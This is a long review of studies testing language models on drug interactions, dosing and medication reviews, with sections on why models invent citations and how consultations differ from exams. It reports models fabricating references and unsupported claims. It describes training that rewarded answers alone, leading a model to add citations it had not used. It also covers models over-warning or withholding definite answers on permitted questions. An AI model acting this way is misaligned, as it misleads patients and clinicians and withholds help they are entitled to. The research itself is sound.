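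Other early results seem to have depended heavily on whether the test used textbook drug pairs or real patients' drug lists. Lee and colleagues cite a 2023 test by Juhi and colleagues in which ChatGPT identified 39 of 40 common interactions, and a 2024 study by Krishnan and colleagues in which ChatGPT-3.5 had a sensitivity of between 6% and 16% on data from hospital patients. According to *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support*, a 2026 review, models do well on common interactions but fail on rare ones and on guidelines published after their training.

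### GPT-5 before surgery and in intensive care

Lee and colleagues tested the free version of GPT-5 on 40 invented patients, most of them elderly, who were about to have an operation. A typical case paired a regular medicine with a painkiller or anaesthetic, such as fluoxetine with methadone. The researchers asked about each case twice, from two new accounts, and compared the answers with Lexicomp. An answer counted as correct only if it covered all the interactions that Lexicomp graded C, D or X and gave suitable advice. GPT-5 got 39 of 40 right in the first run and 37 of 40 in the second, or 95% overall.

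All four wrong answers named at least one major interaction but left something out. One did not mention that fluoxetine affects the breakdown of methadone, and another omitted the combined effect of duloxetine and morphine on blood pressure. GPT-5 answered each of these four cases correctly in the other run, so the failures reflect variation between answers more than missing knowledge. A patient who asks only once would not know whether the answer was complete.

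The test did not measure false alarms, because every case contained an interaction. A program that warned about every pair of drugs would have missed no interactions. OpenEvidence also generated the cases, and although an anaesthesiologist reviewed them, a language model may tend to pick interactions that other language models can identify.

Ceylan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a harder task, using the drug lists of 101 patients in a Turkish hospital who were on a median of eight drugs each. Eight drugs make 28 pairs, while the two or three drugs in most of the surgical cases make only one or three. The researchers asked only for interactions of grade D or X and used UpToDate as the reference.

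| UpToDate's grade for the pair | GPT-5's D or X warnings | Share of all warnings |
|---|---|---|
| No interaction listed | 349 | 48.1% |
| B (no action needed) | 35 | 4.8% |
| C (monitor) | 262 | 36.1% |
| D (consider a change) | 59 | 8.1% |
| X (avoid) | 21 | 2.9% |
| Total | 726 | 100% |

Nearly half the warnings were for drug pairs with no interaction listed in UpToDate. Another 41% were for interactions that UpToDate rates as less serious. GPT-5 produced at least one D or X warning for each of the 17 patients who had no serious interaction by UpToDate's grades.

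Despite its many warnings, the model missed 25 interactions that UpToDate grades D. If these are in addition to the 59 grade D interactions it flagged, it caught about 70% of the total.

The sensitivity of 69.8% and specificity of 52.4% in the paper's abstract measure how closely the model's severity grades matched the database's, not how well the model detected interactions. Ceylan and colleagues left out the 17 patients without a serious interaction, then counted grade D as positive and grade X as negative. The paper also reports that UpToDate found a median of zero interactions per patient, which cannot be right if 84 of the 101 had at least one. The counts of individual warnings are easier to interpret.

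Over-warning also appeared in a test that used human experts as the reference. Ceylan and colleagues cite Tayeb and colleagues, who in 2025 compared ChatGPT-5 with a panel of oral surgeons on 500 standardised cases. ChatGPT-5 caught 98.0% of the interactions that called for action, but its specificity was only 56.7%.

### Tests in which models did well

When the question names the drugs and has a settled answer, current models are usually right. In November 2025, Kudaş put 150 questions about kidney-transplant drugs to GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1, Gemini and Claude, with search off. Two transplant pharmacists and a transplant physician graded the answers without knowing which model had written them. GPT-5.1 answered 91.3% of the questions accurately and usably, and the other three models answered 85.3% to 87.3% that well, but these differences could be due to chance. On the questions about major interactions,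 GPT-5.1 got 35 of 37 right.

Most of the remaining answers were correct but too vague to act on, such as advice to monitor drug levels without saying whether they would rise or fall. Drug Topics' *Can ChatGPT be trusted to provide medication information to patients* describes the same weakness in an assessment of 240 ChatGPT answers. The graders scored 92.5% as completely correct but only 80.8% as complete. They often took points off for interactions because the chatbot gave general advice to tell a doctor instead of naming the drugs to avoid.

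Of the four models' 600 answers in Kudaş's study, 20 (3.3%) contained an error that could plausibly lead to harm. GPT-5.1 had the lowest rate, at 1.3%, while GPT-4.1 and Claude had the highest, at 4.7% each. Kudaş declared no conflict of interest and no outside funding. The paper's limitations section describes GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 as "simulated next-generation models", although OpenAI had released both, which leaves some doubt about what Kudaş tested.

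Models have also beaten pharmacists on a written test. Yang, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Level and Beyond*, built RxBench from Chinese textbooks for clinical pharmacists. It covers 14 kinds of prescribing error, one of which includes drug interactions. Twenty-seven pharmacists from three hospitals took a 100-question version without books. On questions with one correct option, xAI's Grok-4 scored 94.1%, against 90.2% for the most senior pharmacists. On short-answer questions, which require finding the fault in a prescription and proposing a remedy, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 0.431 out of 1, while the most senior pharmacists averaged 0.322.

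Grok-4's score fell from 94.1% on the single-choice questions to 0.390 on the short answers. The pharmacists' scores fell just as steeply, so the drop doesn't prove that models can only pick from a list of options. Part of it must come from the marking, which gave no points if the candidate put the error in the wrong category. The test does show that leading models do at least as well as the people who check prescriptions when the cases are as tidy as those in a textbook.

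*Improving Drug–Drug Interaction Detection in Surgical Inpatients* (Sivakumar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested Katana AI, a specialised medical model, on the medication charts of 39 real surgical patients taking 293 medicines in total. The results were checked against the British National Formulary, the standard UK drug reference. Katana reported 125 interactions, of which 117 (93.6%) were accurate. Pharmacists reached 85.9% and took 227 seconds per review, compared with Katana's 32. ChatGPT did much worse than either.

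The 93.6% is a positive predictive value, so it does not measure how many interactions Katana missed. The abstract does not name the version of ChatGPT or state whether any researcher has an interest in Katana. Even so, the result suggests that a model can produce false alarms at a lower rate than GPT-5 did in intensive care.

High average marks can hide dangerous omissions. In *Comparative Analysis of Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems in Solving Clinical Pharmacy Problems*, Li, Du and colleagues (2025) asked eight chatbots 48 questions in February 2025. The best, DeepSeek-R1, averaged 9.4 out of 10 for checking prescriptions. Yet most chatbots failed to mention critical contraindications, such as the danger of giving the tuberculosis drug ethambutol to a patient with an inflamed optic nerve. Under the scoring rules, an incomplete answer lost two points, so an answer could omit such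 a danger and still score 8 out of 10.

### Consultations and over-the-counter doses

During a consultation, a patient may mention another medicine in passing, and the model has to identify it as relevant. *RxSafeBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,443 simulated consultations. The risk was a drug interaction in 1,380 of them and a contraindication, a condition that makes a drug unsafe for the patient, in the other 1,063. After reading each dialogue, the model chose among three drugs: one that would treat the illness safely, one that would treat it but was unsafe for this patient, and one for a different illness.

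Guessing would score 33%. On the interaction cases, the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 38.1%, GPT-4 scored 30.4%, and the eight models averaged 28.2%. On contraindications, DeepSeek-R1 scored 59.3%. The below-chance average suggests that the models tended towards a wrong option, perhaps because the unsafe drug fitted the symptoms best.

The answer key may also contain errors. A language model wrote the dialogues, GPT-4 selected the best ones, and a program counted a drug as safe if the database did not list the relevant risk. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models struggle most when a dialogue implies a risk without stating it. That is plausible, but they did not score implied and stated risks separately. All eight models are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of how models perform in late 2026.

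Dosing mistakes resemble interaction errors because in both cases the model has to combine several facts about what a person has already taken. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents DoseBench, a benchmark of 230 questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen, most of them from Reddit. Two people marked each question "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" according to the limits on US product labels. "Ambiguous" mostly meant that the question left out something essential, such as the time of the last dose. In one case GPT-4o-mini approved 2,000 mg of paracetamol twice a day because the total stayed within the daily maximum of 4,000 mg, although the limit for a single dose is 1,000 mg.

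The eight models answered between 44.8% and 62.2% of the questions correctly. Always answering "no" would have scored 49.6%. The models approved between 14.0% and 60.5% of the doses that the labels prohibit. Six of the eight date from 2024, and most of those are small. The newest, GPT-5.6-terra, approved 14.9% of the prohibited doses and correctly refused only 48.2%. It called most of the remaining questions ambiguous, which is safer than approving the dose but does not tell the user to stop.

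Kousar and colleagues then tried two remedies. When they added a checklist of things to consider, every model approved fewer prohibited doses. GPT-5.4-mini approved none, but it withheld a definite answer so often that its accuracy fell from 62.2% to 30.9%. When they supplied the label facts instead, all eight models became more accurate, though six became worse at identifying missing information. GPT-5.6-terra's accuracy rose from 54.8% to 67.0%, but it still approved 14.9% of the prohibited doses despite being given the limits.

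DoseBench is a strict test because the models must give a verdict from a single message, whereas a chatbot in ordinary use could ask when the last dose was. OpenAI, which made three of the eight models, gave the researchers free credits to use its systems.

### Reviewing the medicines of real patients

Normand and colleagues ran the test closest to ordinary practice. They gave gpt-oss-120b the coded health records of 277 adults in north-west England and asked it to find problems with their medicines, including interactions, without using reference books. An experienced clinician then checked every finding and recommendation.

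The clinician judged that 206 patients had a problem that needed action, and the model flagged all of them (100% sensitivity). Of the 71 patients without a problem, it correctly left 59 unflagged (83.1% specificity). It identified every problem correctly for 121 of the 206 patients, and for 71 of those 121 it also proposed the right action. Its reviews were therefore fully correct for only about a third of the patients who needed action, and for 46.9% of all 277 patients when the 59 correctly left unflagged are included.

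The model's positive predictive value was 94.5%, but the researchers had deliberately picked many patients with risky prescriptions. If only one patient in ten had a problem, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 40%. Both figures may also be too high, because the clinician saw the model's output before making a judgement. When the researchers ran the model again on the patients it had not flagged, it left them unflagged only 62.9% of the time.

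Wrong facts about drugs, such as the supposed ingredients of Monomil XL, accounted for 25 of the 178 failures. Far more often, the model misapplied correct pharmacology. For a frail 80-year-old woman, it recommended restarting four heart medicines that she had stopped nine months earlier. It treated prescriptions for 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg of ramipril as duplicates and advised stopping the smaller tablet, although the patient needed both for a 3.75 mg dose. Its reviews were worse for patients on many medicines, who are also most exposed to interactions. They averaged 0.83 out of 1 for patients on up to four medicines and 0.65 for those on fifteen or more.

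A clinician estimated the harm that the faulty advice would have caused if someone had followed it without checking. About 92% of the failures would have caused no harm or only mild harm, and 7.5% would have caused moderate harm. One failure, an instruction to stop the heart drug verapamil at once, might have caused severe harm. Errors in emergency prescribing could be worse, because long-term medicines leave time to correct a mistake.

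The researchers also ran Gemma-3-27B, which had done well on the Spanish specialist exam. A judge model gave its medication reviews an average of 0.196 out of 1, compared with 0.459 for gpt-oss-120b. The comparison somewhat favours gpt-oss-120b, because the answer key came from the clinician's comments on that model's reviews. Still, Gemma's low score suggests a model can rank highly in a specialist exam but be poor at reviewing prescriptions.

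### Who decides what counts as an interaction?

A false-alarm rate depends on the reference used to check the warnings. Interaction databases differ in which drugs they cover, how they weigh the evidence and where they draw the line between minor and serious interactions, so a warning that is false according to one may be correct according to another. Ceylan and colleagues acknowledge this and call UpToDate a comparator instead of a gold standard.

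Lowering the threshold to count grade C interactions as real, as Lee and colleagues did, is enough to raise the share of justified warnings in the intensive-care study from 11% to 47%. The researchers also did not count deliberate combinations, such as two drugs for high blood pressure, as interactions. Some of the 349 warnings that UpToDate appears not to support may concern such pairs. Others may rest on weak evidence that UpToDate's editors rejected and another publisher accepted.

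"Invented" warnings therefore include both false claims and disputed judgements. The claim that Monomil XL contains an opioid is false, as is any warning about a nonexistent drug, which other researchers have used as a test. A warning about a real pair on which the databases differ is a disputed judgement. The 349 warnings probably include both kinds, but Ceylan and colleagues did not have experts sort them. Disagreement between databases does not account for most of the excess, however. The prompt asked for serious interactions only, and 297 of the warnings concerned pairs that UpToDate lists with a grade of B or C. The model exaggerated these interactions, and over-warning is no more useful from a chatbot than from a database.

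Before their main test, Normand and colleagues checked whether doctors' past medication reviews could serve as the answer key. Within three months, 30.8% of patients whose review had found a problem had their medicines changed, compared with 30.2% of those whose review had found none. The records could not separate patients with a problem from those without one, so the researchers needed a clinician to judge every case.

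## Why models invent studies and interactions

Researchers have traced many of these errors to three causes. The facts a medical answer needs, such as a paper's PMID or the effect of a rare drug pair, seldom appear in training text, while sentences of the same form are very common. The tests developers use to compare models reward guessing over answering "I don't know". Models also tend to answer as if a question's premises were true, even when the question names a drug that does not exist.

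### Rare facts in a familiar form

Medical references follow a fixed format of authors, title, journal, year, volume and pages. Training text contains millions of references, so models learn the format almost perfectly, but any one reference may appear only once or not at all. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* reports that many invented references in neurocritical care, a small specialty, were complete, with coherent volume and page numbers, so readers could tell them from real ones only by searching databases.

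Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that ordinary training on facts of this kind leads a model to make some up, even if the training text contains no errors. Their proof compares generating statements with the easier task of judging them. It covers base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained further to become chatbots.

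1. Sort all plausible statements into valid ones and errors, and call the number of each |V| and |E|.
2. Make a test in which half the items are valid statements from the same source as the training text and half are errors picked at random. The task is to judge which are valid.
3. Let the language model take the test. It gives every statement a probability, so count its verdict as "valid" if that probability is above 1/|E| and as "error" if not.
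4. Look at the errors it wrongly accepts. Each has a probability above 1/|E|, so if the model accepts 10% of all possible errors, those errors make up at least 10% of what it generates.
5. Look at the valid statements it wrongly rejects, which all have low probabilities. A calibrated model generates low-probability statements about as often as they occur in real text. Because errors vastly outnumber valid statements, nearly all the low-probability statements it generates will be errors.

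Adding the two kinds of mistake together gives

model's error rate ≥ 2 × (share of test items misjudged) − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. Kalai and colleagues show that the usual training objective pushes δ towards zero.

The paper's main example is birthdays. Each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, and nothing else about the person reveals which is correct. A PMID is a more extreme case, with one correct number and about 40 million wrong ones. If a paper's PMID never appeared in the training text, a model can only guess whether a proposed number is correct. It will be wrong half the time, and the formula then gives an error rate near 100% when the model generates a PMID itself.

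The proof also gives a minimum rate at which a base model will get such facts wrong. Suppose 20% of the entries in a long list of citations are to papers cited only once. An old result of Alan Turing's implies that the next entry has about a 20% chance of being to a paper not yet on the list. Similarly, if 20% of the facts of some kind appear exactly once in the training text, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of such facts wrong. The full bound subtracts some small corrections, one of which is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples, or about 1.5 percentage points for 100 million examples.

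This fits what Topaz and colleagues found when models named real papers from memory. The models nearly always got the journal right, which a model can often guess from the topic. They got the author list right only about half the time, and it follows no pattern that a model could learn. These results do not test the theorem, because a test would require counting how often each reference occurs in a model's training text.

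The theorem does not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer a fixed set of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would make no errors, but it would not be calibrated in their sense. Later stages of training can also make a model less calibrated, as happened with GPT-4, so the bound does not apply directly to the chatbots that doctors use.

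*Innovation* (2026) builds on an earlier version of the theory, which Kalai and Vempala published as *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and notes that the earlier version has no notion of truth apart from the training source. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia does not contain. This works for PMIDs, because any pairing of paper and number that PubMed lacks is false, but it works badly for drug interactions. A model that has learned which drugs block an enzyme and which drugs the enzyme breaks down could correctly predict an interaction that nobody has described, and the definition would count that prediction as a hallucination. The 2025 proof avoids the problem by sorting statements into valid ones and errors at the start.

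Models can also repeat falsehoods in their training text, including invented references in published papers, which Retraction Watch describes in *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

### What a drug's name gives away

A thousand drugs make 499,500 possible pairs, so researchers have studied only a small fraction of them. Unlike PMIDs, drugs follow patterns, and a model can use these when it lacks a specific fact. For example, official drug names have standard endings that mark the drug's class, such as -cillin for penicillins.

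In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how far models rely on these endings. For each of 653 real drugs from an American Medical Association list, they invented a drug name by joining a made-up stem to the real ending (dimicillin), and a nonsense word by joining the same stem to a made-up ending (dimiglimto). They then asked ten models to choose what each name meant from four options: the definition that the ending implied, two unrelated definitions and "non-existent drug". In a second task, they asked whether the supposed drug was effective for a particular condition.

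The models accepted the invented drugs more often than the nonsense words, and some described dimicillin as a treatment for bacterial infections. Larger models were more likely to choose the definition that the ending implied. But when the researchers tried ten different stems with each ending on two models, only a few endings produced the effect every time. Asking the models to reason step by step made them more cautious about invented drugs, but slightly worse at recognising real ones.

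Mo and colleagues also measured how much of a model's recognition of a real drug comes from its ending:

ending's share = (p for invented drug − p for nonsense word) / (p for real drug − p for nonsense word)

Here p is the probability the model gives to the correct definition. If p is 0.9 for ampicillin, 0.7 for dimicillin and 0.1 for dimiglimto, the ending accounts for (0.7 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1), or 75%. On the multiple-choice task, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, recognised 206 of the 653 drugs mainly by their endings and 157 mainly by their full names. It did not reliably distinguish another 250 from nonsense. On the treatment questions, it relied mainly on the full name for 187 drugs and on the ending for 110.

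Relying on a drug name's ending leads a model to mix up related drugs. When the researchers asked OLMo-3-7B, another small model, about seliciclib, it gave the targets, trials and evidence of benefit of other drugs ending in -ciclib as if they were seliciclib's. Such an answer could easily cite a real trial of the wrong drug. Reliance on endings might also explain why gpt-oss-120b gave three different accounts of Monomil XL in the NHS test, because brand names have no standard endings. Nobody has tested that explanation.

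Mo and colleagues found experimental evidence that the ending of a drug's name itself influences the answer. In two small models, they copied the internal activity produced by a real ending into a run on a nonsense word, which raised the probability of the answer that the ending implied. The link with rarity is only correlational. OLMo's training text is public, so the researchers could count how often each drug appeared in it. On the multiple-choice task, the model relied more on the endings of rarer drugs, but the correlation was weak (−0.21). On the treatment questions, the correlation was −0.06, which could be due to chance. Rare drugs may also differ from common ones in other ways, such as being newer.

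### Scoring that rewards guessing

Developers could use the later stages of training to teach a model to say when it does not know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Guessing therefore never lowers a model's score, and even a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while a blank earns none. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and MedQA gives none either.

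If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses c points, the expected score from guessing is p − c(1 − p), where p is the probability of being right. This is positive only when p is above c/(1 + c). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the examiner should set c = t/(1 − t).

| Points lost for a wrong answer, per point for a correct one | Answering pays when confidence is above |
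|---|---|
| 0 (USMLE, MedQA) | 0% |
| 1/3 (Spanish specialist exam) | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

(Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their own formula gives 3.)

On the Spanish exam, known as the MIR, a blind guess among the four options earns an average of ¼ × 3 − ¾ × 1 = 0 points, the same as a blank. A candidate who can rule out one option gains an average of ⅓ × 3 − ⅔ × 1 = ⅓ of a point by guessing among the rest. The scoring rule removes the reward for pure guesswork but still rewards some answers that are more likely wrong than right. To discourage answers given with less than 90% confidence, the examiners would have to deduct 27 points for each mistake.

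Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold in each question's instructions in the benchmarks that developers already compete on. They doubt that separate hallucination tests would change much while the main rankings still reward guessing.

Their calculation shows which strategy earns the highest score, but not that developers' pursuit of high scores makes chatbots guess. Chatbots tested on the same public benchmarks behave very differently, and developers can evidently train a model to abstain. Claude Opus 4.8 declined more than half of the requests for references in Topaz and colleagues' test. The older chatbots in Tiller and colleagues' audit refused only two of 250 questions, and both refusals came from Meta AI, according to BMJ Future Health (2026).

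### Rewarding the answer but not the evidence

The best experimental evidence that rewards matter concerns a slightly different scoring fault. Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, trained a small model to search clinical guidelines, drug information and PubMed abstracts, list claims citing the passages it found, and then answer a medical question. They first trained it on about 38,000 worked examples, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each question several times and training strengthens whatever earned the highest reward.

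One version earned a reward only for a correct final answer. Another earned that reward only if every claim on its list also passed a check. A separate program estimated how likely it was that the cited passage supported the claim, and the estimate had to exceed 0.7. If even one claim failed, a correct answer earned nothing, and the model lost 0.25 points. If all the claims passed with an average of 0.9, a correct answer earned 1.45 points. (Both totals leave out two smaller terms, which rewarded relevant searches and penalised unnecessary ones.)

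| Training | Correct answers on four benchmarks | Claims without support from a cited passage |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 69.6% | 16.5% |
| Plus reward for the answer alone | 74.6% | 31.8% |
| Plus reward for answer and evidence | 75.1% | 4.7% |

Rewarding only the answer raised the exam score by five points and nearly doubled the share of unsupported claims. Chen and colleagues call these claims "fabricated", but they include both claims with no citation and claims that the cited passage does not support. The errors are more like citing the wrong paper than inventing one.

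In a further test, the researchers replaced the retrieved passages with irrelevant ones. The model rewarded for evidence lost 16.6 points of accuracy, while the model rewarded only for answers lost 5.2. This suggests that the second model had been answering largely from memory and adding citations it hadn't relied on. On open health conversations from OpenAI's HealthBench test, rewarding only the answer raised the safety score by 0.8 points, which could be chance. Rewarding the evidence as well raised it by another 13.2 points.

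In the main test, GPT-5.5 judged whether the passages supported the claims. Two physicians then checked 300 cited claims, half from each of the two models trained with rewards, and agreed with GPT-5.5 on 91.3% of them. They found that 29.9% of the claims from the model rewarded only for answers were unsupported, compared with 5.2% from the other model. But the researchers had deliberately added claims that GPT-5.5 had rejected, so these percentages do not estimate how often each model makes unsupported claims. Oddly, they were still almost the same as the rates in the full set. The physicians' check supports the finding that the model rewarded only for answers makes more unsupported claims, but it is little evidence of how large the difference is.

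Most of the experiments used a model with seven billion parameters, far smaller than the leading chatbots. Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern in a model twice that size, but not in anything larger. GPT-4o, with the same search tools but not the special training, left 8.8% of its claims unsupported. Developers of commercial models may already reward good evidence, but they seldom publish enough detail to tell.

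### Going along with the question

Some questions contain a false premise, such as that a made-up drug exists. A model that accepts the premise has to invent the rest of its answer. Henry, Smith and colleagues' *Drug or Pokémon?* (2026) tested whether models can recognise made-up medicines. Mo and colleagues note that models mistook the names of Pokémon, the cartoon creatures, for real drugs when the names appeared in medication lists. Few of these names have a standard drug ending, so the ending cannot be the whole explanation. A name's place on a medication list also implies that it is a medicine.

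In 2025, Omar and colleagues tested six chatbots with 300 medical questions, each containing one invented detail, such as a blood test called "serum neurostatin" or a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign". The chatbots elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of cases, according to HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info*. One described the nonexistent Helkand disease as a rare genetic disorder that causes diarrhoea. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* reports that adding a one-line warning to the prompt cut these errors nearly in half.

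The one-sentence warning helped a lot, but many errors remained. Because every question contained an invention, the test could not show whether the warning also made the chatbots treat real diseases and tests as suspect. This is a risk because the checklist in DoseBench made GPT-5.4-mini safer but halved its accuracy.

In February 2026, Omar and colleagues published a much larger study in *The Lancet Digital Health*. They gave 20 models 3.4 million prompts based on hospital discharge notes, invented patient cases and social media posts, all containing false medical information, according to a summary by the University of Nebraska Medical Center. The models had to detect false recommendations and identify faulty arguments. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that false advice misled the models more often in realistic discharge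 notes than in social media posts. Larger models tended to resist the misinformation better, with exceptions, according to *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation*.

The result matters for hospitals because a product that summarises records will process mostly text in this authoritative style. The style alone may not have caused the models' errors, since the notes and the posts were different texts and may have contained different kinds of falsehood. To isolate the effect of style, researchers would have to put the same false claim in both formats.

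A model can go along with a false premise even when it has the knowledge to reject it. *When helpfulness backfires* tested this in 2025 with illogical requests about common drugs, using pairs of brand and generic names for the same medicine. The models often complied. More medical training data would not fix this failure, because the models already had the relevant facts.

The tendency varies widely between models. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, researchers asked 57 models to classify 200 invented species of microbe and told them they could answer "NA" for an unknown species. The models classified between 0.5% and 92% of the invented species anyway. GPT-5-nano had the lowest rate, though it is a small model that presumably knows less microbiology than the full GPT-5, which had a rate of 2.5%. A model that answered "NA" to everything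 would have scored perfectly, so the test doesn't measure accuracy on real species. But it shows that some current models reject nearly all invented names when the prompt explicitly allows it.

A missing attachment can have the same effect as an invented name. Siddharth Vohra of Carnegie Mellon University asked models to describe a medical image without supplying one. In 18% of cases, they gave a diagnosis based on the patient's age, sex and race instead of asking for the image, according to the university's *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data*.

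HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* describes a remedy proposed by van der Linden and Kyrychenko. Developers would train a model on false health claims while instructing it to produce misinformation, so that it learns to recognize such claims and is less likely to repeat them when asked to be helpful.

### Which cause explains which error

Sparse training data best explains why models get references wrong when they answer from memory. The user's request helps trigger the error, since the models Ahmed and colleagues tested gave almost no PMIDs unless told to.

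Wrong-paper citations from models with search need another explanation, since the search returns documents that contain the correct identifiers. The *MedAgent-R1* experiment shows that training that rewards only answers can produce these errors. Such training could also explain Jeong's finding that DeepSeek-V4 answered almost a third of one set of questions without searching. But Jeong did not vary how the models were trained, so this explanation is a guess.

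The model in the NHS test usually had the pharmacology right but misapplied it, which suggests that most errors in reviewing patients' medicines do not come from missing facts. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review, reports that Kim and colleagues attributed more than 64% of the medical hallucinations they identified to faulty reasoning rather than gaps in knowledge, but it urges caution because the figure comes from one dataset. GPT-5 missed some interactions in one run of Lee and colleagues' surgical cases but found them in the other, probably because it picks each token partly by chance.

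False alarms are the least understood of these errors. GPT-5 may have given so many in the intensive-care study because the researchers asked for serious interactions, which implied that there were some to find. Developers may also have trained the model to err on the side of caution. Ceylan and colleagues did not vary the wording, so their data cannot separate these explanations. Giving the model the same drug lists with a note that some patients have no serious interaction would show how much the wording contributes.

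## What changes when an exam question becomes a conversation

The researchers' wording may explain some of GPT-5's false alarms, and wording varies far more outside an exam. A user may also leave out an important fact, as the daughter did when she asked about warfarin and Bactrim without naming her mother's knee medicine. The model then has to work out what to ask, and each of its replies affects what the user writes next.

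### What the exam question supplies

An examiner supplies a clear question, a short list of answers, and the relevant facts, already selected and put into medical language. *AutoMedic* (2025), which turns exam questions into simulated consultations, reports that more than 70% of MedQA questions included basics such as how long the symptoms had lasted and the patient's past illnesses.

In practice, doctors collect these facts by taking a history. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, cite a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the doctors' diagnosis after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final diagnosis. Hua and colleagues argue that tests built on finished case descriptions leave out history-taking.

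To demonstrate the problem, the researchers wrote four cases that each open with a short, vague message. One begins "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning". The patient later mentions diabetes, a skipped insulin dose, stomach pain and strange breathing, which together suggest a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood. In July 2026 they ran each case once on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Nine of the 12 first replies gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any question. None of the three models began by asking the vomiting patient about chronic illness or regular medicines.

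A short instruction to ask questions first eliminated the early advice in all 12 runs. Even with that instruction, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medicines in its first reply. Developers can easily change when a model asks questions, but getting it to ask the right one seems harder. Four cases are too few for a reliable rate, and early advice is not always unsafe. Without the instruction, the models still corrected eight of nine dangerous plans, such as going to sleep instead of seeking help, once the patient stated them.

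Users also play down their symptoms. Hua and colleagues cite a 2026 study of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health product, by Ramaswamy and colleagues. When friends or relatives made light of the symptoms in a borderline case, the odds of a change in the recommended urgency were 11.7 times as high (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), and most changes were towards less urgent care. According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), the same study found that the product recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases suited to home care.

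### CRAFT-MD: exam cases turned into dialogues

The best-known early comparison of vignettes and conversations is CRAFT-MD, which Johri, Jeong and colleagues presented in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, published in January 2025. They used 2,000 cases, 1,800 of them from MedQA. In one condition, the tested model read the whole vignette. In another, a second language model played the patient and used the vignette to answer the tested model's questions in everyday language. They ran both conditions with four answer options and with none.

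| What GPT-4 received | Correct with four options | Correct with no options |
|---|---|---|
| The whole vignette | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| A dialogue in which it asked questions | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| A summary of that dialogue | 66.9% | 27.2% |
| The patient's opening description only | 52.0% | 13.3% |

Removing the options from the vignette lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 33.4 points, and replacing the vignette with a dialogue lowered it by 19.3. Both changes together lowered it from 82.0% to 26.4%. The options were especially helpful when the model had little information. Given only the opening description, GPT-4 picked the right option about half the time but named the diagnosis without options in only 13.3% of cases.

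Johri and colleagues suspected that models struggle to combine facts scattered over many messages, so they condensed each dialogue into a paragraph. This recovered only 4.2 of the 19.3 points lost. Most of the loss probably came from facts that never came up in the dialogue. Dermatologists who reviewed a sample of the conversations judged that GPT-4 had collected a complete relevant history in 71% of them.

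The scores without answer options may be too low. Some exam vignettes fit several diagnoses once the options are removed, and the simulated patient sometimes denied a symptom only because the vignette did not mention it. GPT-4 and the other models tested are several generations old, so these figures do not show how current models perform.

### KlinikeBench: the right diagnosis from an incomplete consultation

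Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *KlinikeBench*, tested 31 models, many of them current, in September 2026. Thirty-five clinicians from Canada and China wrote 333 cases, each with a simulated patient and a set of commands for tasks such as reading records, ordering tests and making referrals. The model has 32 turns, including commands, in which to question the patient, investigate and record a diagnosis. It passes a case only if it meets four criteria:

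- It records the correct diagnosis or an alternative that the clinicians accept.
- It uses every command that the case requires. The median case requires five.
- The details of its commands, such as the test it orders, satisfy the conditions set for the case.
- It asks about every topic on a must-ask list, which has four entries in the median case. A topic that the patient volunteers does not count unless the model also asks about it.

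Each of the four criteria is worth 1 if met and 0 if not. The case score is their product, so missing any one criterion makes the score zero.

| Model | Correct diagnosis | All required commands used | Must-ask topics covered, on average | All four criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.7% | 44.1% | 89.9% | 29.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.4% | 39.3% | 88.0% | 24.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 53.2% | 73.5% | 23.4% |
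| GPT-4o (2024) | 66.4% | 12.9% | 79.5% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 13.8% | 87.8% | 8.1% |

Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall score, yet it met every criterion in fewer than a third of the cases. Much of the gap between 90.7% and 29.4% is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a model uses each required command 85% of the time, asks about each must-ask topic 90% of the time and gets 90.7% of diagnoses right. If these successes are independent, its chance of passing a case with five commands and four topics is

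0.85⁵ × 0.90⁴ × 0.907 ≈ 0.26.

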